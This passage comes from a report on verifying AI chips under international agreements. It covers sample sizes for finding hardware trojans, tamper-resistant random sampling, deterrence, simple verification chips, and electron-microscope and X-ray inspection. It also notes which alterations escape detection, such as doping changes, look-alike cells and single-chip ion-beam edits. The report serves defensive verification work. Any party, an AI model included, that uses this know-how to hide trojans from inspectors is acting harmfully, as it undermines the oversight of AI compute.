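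The value of f depends on how the maker altered the chips. A factory prints each layer through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. If the trojan is in the masks, every die printed with them contains it, so f is 1 and a few scans are enough. Even if each scan has only a 50 per cent chance of recognising the change, five scans have a 97 per cent chance of finding it. One beamline could do five scans of 400 hours each in about five months.

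This assumes that the scans miss the trojan independently, as they would if random noise hid it. If the altered cell looks the same as the original in an X-ray image, every scan will miss it for the same reason. Changes to the doping may be invisible in this way, so q for them could be close to zero, in which case no sample would be large enough.

A maker could also alter only one of the copies on a mask. The standard exposure field holds six square dies of die A's size. If one of the six is altered, inspectors need 17 scans. More dies fit in the field when they are smaller, so the altered copy is harder to find. With 200 in the field, as for die B, inspectors would need about 600 scans.

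A foundry could instead use a second, altered set of masks for part of its production. Factories usually process wafers in lots of 25, and a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 600 dies of 1 square centimetre, so a million dies fill about 67 lots. If the foundry alters one whole lot, a random sample needs about 200 dies to have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. If inspectors take one die from each lot, they need only 67 scans and are certain to include an altered die. To be sure of including a die from a single altered wafer, they would need one from every wafer, or about 1,700. Sampling this way requires reliable records of which wafer each die came from.

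A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because it needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. A government could order a factory to keep the change secret, but each person who knows about it is a possible whistleblower.

Changes to individual chips are much harder to find. Engineers debugging a new design sometimes use a focused ion beam to cut and reconnect wires on a single chip. A state could alter ten chips in a million this way. Inspectors would then have to scan about 260,000 chips for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip, or 950,000 if only one had been altered. The formula above doesn't apply here because it assumes that the sample is a small part of the fleet. Ion-beam repairs tend to leave holes and patches of metal larger than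 the finest wires, so a faster, coarser scan might reveal some of them.

### What makes a draw fair

These sample sizes assume that an altered chip is as likely to be drawn as any other. The maker will try to prevent that, for instance by offering clean chips for inspection and delivering altered ones later.

It is not enough for a buyer to order a few spare chips and test them, according to *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of the blockchain organisation Flashbots. The buyer also has to convince other parties, and it may be working with the maker. In an AI agreement, the state that runs the data centre may also control the chip factory, so the other state has to take part in the random selection of chips to test.

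The notes outline a sampling procedure. The maker first registers every chip in a batch. A public source of random numbers, which neither side controls, then determines which chips are analyzed. The testers publish their results, and a second random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers. The first draw comes after registration because a maker that knew the selection before finishing production could leave those chips intact and alter the rest.

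The second draw, which assigns chips to data centres at random, makes it harder to get an altered chip to a particular one. If ten chips in a fleet of a million are altered and the target data centre receives 1 per cent of the fleet, it has about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one of them. Random assignment helps less when the cheating state runs much of the fleet itself, because a state with 40 per cent of the chips would expect to receive four of the ten.

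After the draw, nobody must be able to swap the selected chips on their way to the beamline or the others on their way to the data centres. Serial numbers help with record-keeping but prove little on their own, since a maker can put any number on an altered chip. Inspectors would also need tamper-evident packaging, cameras and people to accompany the shipments.

Inspectors could also sample chips already in use. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors arrive at short notice and at random times, name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, and have the operator hand them over. This proposal is for ordinary tampering inspections. If inspectors X-rayed some of those chips at a synchrotron, they could also catch swaps made after delivery.

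Random sampling can be combined with targeted scans. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that companies usually reserve their most thorough tests for small samples, high-risk lots and parts that another test has flagged. Under the proposal in the Flashbots notes, whistleblowers could nominate chips for analysis if they put down a deposit, presumably to discourage frivolous tips. Targeted scans should be done in addition to the random sample, because a maker might learn how to avoid suspicion.

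The inspectors also need testing. The notes suggest secretly mixing in some chips with known alterations and revealing the list afterwards. This would show whether the inspectors are doing their work and give an estimate of q. If they found all 20 of 20 planted chips, there would be 95 per cent confidence that q is at least 86 per cent for alterations of that kind. However, the maker would have to produce the altered chips, which the notes acknowledge could create new opportunities for an attack.

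The notes mostly assume that the analysis destroys the chip, which would make it hard to settle a dispute over what the testers found. X-raying a chip leaves its wiring in place, even if the chip no longer works, so a second team can rescan the disputed spot at another synchrotron.

### When one altered chip is enough

According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the number of chips a cheater needs to alter depends on its aim. Evading rules on AI development would take many altered chips. A few might be enough for small-scale violations of rules on how a model is used or modified after training, and one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

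That last possibility is the main reason to check every chip. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspections can constrain a cheater that needs to modify a lot of hardware. But they consider inspecting finished chips hopeless if a single modified device could let an outsider into a trusted group of chips and give access to the unencrypted data there.

If inspectors scan every chip, the chips have to work afterwards, but the radiation dose would probably ruin them. Each die would also need a new package after the scan, which gives someone another chance to swap it. Scanning only a sample avoids both problems because inspectors can throw the scanned chips away. At $30,000 each, 299 chips cost about $9 million, far less than their reconstruction.

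Nor does full checking guarantee success. If q is 95 per cent, a single altered chip still gets through one time in twenty.

Redundancy can make a single altered chip less useful to an attacker. A device with Petrie and Aarne's three processors follows the majority, so an attacker has to control two of them. If two manufacturers collude, each alters 0.1 per cent of its chips, and the chips are combined at random, about one device in a million will contain an altered chip from each. With a single processor per device, the same rate would compromise a thousand devices in a million. Redundancy therefore lets inspectors tolerate a rate of tampering high enough for a sample to detect. Petrie and Aarne warn that extra processors may also make sabotage easier, since one compromised processor might be able to disrupt the AI chip.

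Sampling may also be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya assumes that states would want to keep any cheating secret, and uses a model from cryptography in which cheating stops being worthwhile when

P × C > G

where P is the probability of getting caught, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain. If getting caught costs ten times as much as the cheater stands to gain, P only has to exceed 10 per cent. When 1 per cent of chips are altered, 11 scans achieve that. At 400 hours each, they would take less than one beamline-year.

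Deterrence is weaker when only one chip is altered. With the same costs and gains, inspectors would have to scan over 1,000 chips in a fleet of 10,000, or over 100,000 in a fleet of a million, to deter cheating. Other ways of catching a cheater would help. If whistleblowers or intelligence agencies have an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing the plot, scans with a 10 per cent chance raise the total only to 55 per cent, so a state might reasonably spend the money elsewhere. Deterrence could also fail if a state expected a decisive advantage from cheating and thought it could withstand the consequences.

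A state is also harder to deter if it can pass off an alteration as a manufacturing fault. Real chips contain defects, some of which factory tests miss. Cankaya raises the same problem for verification systems in general and proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. For a suspicious chip, these could start with a second scan of the same spot, continue with scans of other dies from the same wafer and mask position, and end with an analysis of what the changed circuit would do. A random defect should rarely recur in the same place on other dies or form a working circuit. But if the maker altered only one chip and the change was as small as a missing via, inspectors might never prove that the change was deliberate.

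## Simpler chips and electron microscopy as alternatives

Scanning a large fleet could take centuries of beam time, partly because die A is large and finely wired. States negotiating an agreement could choose a simpler verification chip. If they check only a sample, it is also acceptable to destroy the chips they check, so they could use electron microscopes instead of X-rays.

### A small, coarse chip

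Die B has about 3,180 times the area of the Swiss fine scan of 2019, which took 60 hours at 19 nanometres. But die B needs only 50 nanometres, which under the fourth-power law makes each unit of area (50/19)⁴, or 48, times faster to scan:

60 × 3,180 / 48 ≈ 4,000 hours

Scanning die B at 50 nanometres would take about 166 days, based on an extrapolated rate of 100,000 hours per square centimetre. If the full 10,000-fold gain in flux made the scan 10,000 times faster, it would take about 24 minutes, at a forecast rate of 10 hours per square centimetre. Scanning a million such chips would then take about 80 beamline-years, or four years on the world's twenty or so suitable beamlines.

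Adding an hour per chip for mounting and alignment would raise this to 280 beamline-years. The detector would also have to record about 600,000 frames per second at the Swiss spacing, roughly ten times the continuous rate of Rigaku's XSPA. Holler and colleagues' slower forecast implies five days for die B, which would mean 24,000 beamline-years for a million chips.

Computing is less of an obstacle for die B than for die A. Reconstructing die B would cost up to $40,000, more than the price of an H100. But if one verification chip monitored a rack of 72 AI chips, the cost would be less than 2 per cent of the rack's price, well within the 10 per cent that Cankaya expects states and companies to accept.

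Making the chip coarser doesn't prevent radiation damage and may make it worse, because transistors from older processes have thicker insulating layers, which trap more charge. Unless the chips can be hardened against radiation or repaired afterward, even a 24-minute scan is useful only for checking a sample of them.

### What such a chip could do

A 130-nanometre-generation chip the size of die B has room for several hundred thousand logic gates. A circuit that computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a block of data, typically needs tens of thousands. The chip could therefore hash data, sign the result, compare two results and block any output that didn't match.

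The simpler chip could not rerun an AI model, because its memory would hold at most a few hundred kilobytes and even a small language model takes up gigabytes. It would also struggle to read a data centre's network by itself. According to Cankaya, turning the light in a fast optical link into bits takes a sophisticated signal processor, so the verification chip would need another complex chip between it and the fibre.

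Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for using an even simpler chip. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype for checking that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. It runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer with a 1970s processor, the 6502. The computer sorts 262,144 gamma-ray detections into 12 energy bands, compares them with a reference measurement and reports whether they match. A measurement takes two to three minutes.

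The 6502 has 4,237 transistors and 8-micrometre features, and enthusiasts have worked out its complete circuit from photographs of the die. Kütt and Glaser also argue that nobody in the 1970s would have planted a trojan to defeat an inspection system that did not exist yet. This argument applies only to chips made then, and the 6502 is still in production, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had substituted a new one.

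The prototype's processor, a 6502, runs at one million clock cycles per second. A 400-gigabit network link carries 50,000 bytes in each of those cycles, so a chip that monitors AI servers has to be much more capable. Simpler hardware has not solved the inspection problem for warheads either. Kütt and Glaser write that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an inspection system that satisfied both host and inspector.

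### Stripping chips under an electron microscope

Electron microscopes can resolve a few nanometres, but they show only the surface because electrons don't travel far into the material, as Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's account of the 4-nanometre scan. To see a whole chip, technicians photograph the top layer in many small tiles and stitch the images together. They then remove that layer by etching, polishing or ion beam, photograph the next one, and continue down to the transistors.

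In the main published test of this approach against planted changes, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips from different process generations. They removed the silicon from the back by milling and etching, then photographed only the bottom layer, which contains the standard cells. The image of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 tiles, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

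Moos, who had designed the chips, altered the design files after the chips were made, so that ten cells on each chip no longer matched the file. Four were logic cells where the file showed only filler, and six were a different type of cell from the one in the file. The other researchers then searched for the differences without knowing where they were. The rates in the last column were measured, but for only one layer.

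| Process | Area | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time | Hours per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 1,600 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 1,200 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 5,000 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 3,700 |

In total, the researchers found 37 of the 40 changes and had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software took two to five hours per chip.

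Planting the changes in the file rather than on the chip weakens this test less than it weakens the Swiss X-ray test. The software uses the file to look up what type each cell should be, then compares the cell's picture with that of another cell of the same type on the chip. A wrong cell therefore stands out in the same way whether someone altered the file or the chip.

A more serious weakness is that the changes were random, whereas an attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a better method, which averages many copies of each cell and compares the positions of the vias. It detected all the planted changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But in all four processes they found cells with different functions that look practically identical in these images. Most are inverted versions of each other, such as a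 cell that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and one that outputs 1 when they match.

Such pairs were most common in the 28-nanometre process, which is another reason to choose a coarser one. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the similarity comes mainly from the cell designs rather than from poor images, so a better microscope may not help. They recommend that designers avoid look-alike cells, which they say adds little area and barely slows the chip. States could require this for verification chips.

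Dust, which affected 161 cells in the test, is a simpler problem. Ruhr University Bochum notes that a single speck can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Inspectors could strip a second die and ignore alarms that appear on only one of the two. That works for a trojan in the masks, which would appear on both dies, but inspectors would also dismiss a change made to a single chip.

### Faster electron microscopes

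An ordinary electron microscope scans one beam across the chip pixel by pixel, so finer images take much longer. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists imaging times for a 130-nanometre chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres. With a slow scan and tiles 20 micrometres wide, imaging one layer takes about two days at 512 by 512 pixels per tile (39 nanometres per pixel) and almost 31 days at 2,048 by 2,048.

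Multi-beam microscopes are much faster. ZEISS sells one with 91 beams that it says scans a square millimetre in under two minutes with 4-nanometre pixels, or about 3.3 hours per square centimetre. The company also shows a hexagonal image of a stripped chip, 132 by 114 micrometres, that took 1.5 seconds to capture. At that speed, a square centimetre would take 3.7 hours, not counting the time spent moving between tiles.

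Die A might have about 30 layers to photograph, including the via layers between the metal layers. The table compares the imaging time for such a die with the X-ray figures.

| Method | Layers | Detail | Hours per cm² | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-beam electron microscope | 1 | 39 nm pixels | 2,200 | extrapolated |
| Multi-beam electron microscope | 1 | 4 nm pixels | 3.3 | extrapolated |
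| Multi-beam electron microscope | 30 | 4 nm pixels | 100 | extrapolated |
| Swiss X-ray fine scan | all | 19 nm resolution | 4.8 million | measured |
| The same with a 10,000-fold gain | all | 20 nm resolution | 400 | forecast |

A microscope already on sale could therefore image die A in about a quarter of the time forecast for a synchrotron after a 10,000-fold gain. Imaging a sample of 299 dies would take 30,000 hours, or one year on four microscopes. Stripping the layers would add more time, and could well take longer than the imaging, but several teams could prepare dies at once.

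Electron microscopy also needs far less computing. At one byte per pixel, images of 30 layers of die A take up about 190 terabytes, compared with 105 petabytes of X-ray frames. The microscope produces images directly, so it doesn't need phase retrieval, which accounts for most of the $5 million that an X-ray reconstruction of die A would cost. If inspectors are willing to destroy the sampled chips, electron microscopy is the better choice for most of the work.

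### What X-rays still offer

X-rays can image every layer without removing any. Stripping rarely takes off a layer evenly across a whole die, and any part that comes off before it is photographed can't be recovered. If 1 per cent of each layer were lost at random, about 26 per cent of the die's area would have a gap in at least one of 30 layers. Many trojans would still show up in the other layers, but a single extra via might not.

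A second party can also rescan an X-rayed chip, but if the inspectors strip the chip, the accused maker can say that they caused the damage or forged the pictures. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* raises the possibility of stopping halfway and keeping the rest of the chip as evidence. But a half-stripped chip no longer works, so it can't use its secret keys to prove which chip it is. The notes suggest marking the hardware in some other way, or doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount.

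Each of the two states could also photograph every layer on its own microscope before anyone removes that layer. This would double the imaging time but give each state its own record. If other evidence makes a small region suspicious, the states could X-ray that region first, then strip the whole die.

### X-ray machines outside synchrotrons

Laboratory X-ray machines would let a state scan chips at home instead of depending on the few countries that have suitable synchrotrons. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* describes one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An electron microscope focuses its beam on a platinum film on the back of the chip, producing X-rays from a spot less than about 100 nanometres wide. The X-rays spread out as they pass through the chip's wiring and cast a shadow of it on the detector, magnified about 25,000 times. The method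 doesn't need a coherent beam or use phase retrieval.

The team imaged a region of about 25 by 10 micrometres on a 130-nanometre chip from seven angles. The image had a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres and clearly showed wires 160 nanometres wide. The scan took just over 10 hours, though the team found that less than two hours of data would have given a similar image. The full scan ran 20 times faster than the team's previous one and collected 40 times as many photons.

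Ten hours for that area is a measured rate of 4 million hours per square centimetre at 75 to 80 nanometres. At two hours, the rate would be 800,000 hours per square centimetre, and a die the size of die B would take 32,000 hours, or almost four years. A laboratory could run many machines in parallel, but each die would still occupy a machine for years. The method was also destructive in this case, because the team had removed all but six of the circuit layers and thinned the silicon to 8.6 micrometres.

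The team argues that factories, which need failure analysis within about a day, can't rely on synchrotrons. Demand from factories may improve laboratory machines without making whole-die scans practical. For now, laboratory machines could help inspectors recheck a suspicious spot on a chip with coarse features.

### Designs with no mutually trusted chip

Cankaya proposes a verification system in which no chip has to be trusted by both sides. Cankaya's reason is that rival states are unlikely ever to convince each other that a complex chip is clean, partly because changes to the doping are nearly impossible to detect.

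In this design, network taps hash the data that enters and leaves a group of AI servers and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. The inspected state keeps the data and gets a copy of the same signal from a splitter in the optical fibre, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the taps aren't leaking anything else.

Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the inspected state has to feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers in its own data centre. Each side supplies a small cluster that it trusts, and a third party supplies another. The clusters repeat the computation and check whether it followed the rules. A verdict is released only if they agree, and a disagreement triggers an investigation. A trojan in one cluster could therefore block a verdict but not forge one, unless the other clusters had the same flaw.

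A small chip could check the work of a fast but untrusted AI chip. It would give the AI chip the inputs of a past computation, withhold the result that the inspected state had claimed, and compare that result with the AI chip's output. Because the AI chip never receives the claimed result, a trojan in it can't simply return the expected answer. Cankaya cites a research prototype called TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" checks an untrusted processor's work before any output leaves. The sentry's logic is only 3,543 lines of hardware description code.

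Both sides would still have to inspect the parts that control where the data goes, including fibre splitters, one-way optical links and the enclosures around the servers. The simplest splitters are strands of glass fused together, which inspectors can check with a microscope. If a part needs destructive testing, they could replace it and take it to a laboratory. Inspectors would also have to check who made each device, examine any tamper-evident seals, and monitor the cabling and the people who enter the building. They would use sensors to check for data escaping by radio or sound.

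The design is still a working draft. Nobody has built one of its parts, a filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic using only hard-wired logic. The design also depends on each state being able to trust its own chips, and Cankaya counts a chip as trustworthy only if the state relying on it made it domestically.

Another advantage of keeping the trusted part small is that far more countries can make coarse chips than advanced ones. A state that had to buy its chips abroad could strip a random sample and examine it under an electron microscope. It would be checking only for itself, so it wouldn't need to preserve the evidence.
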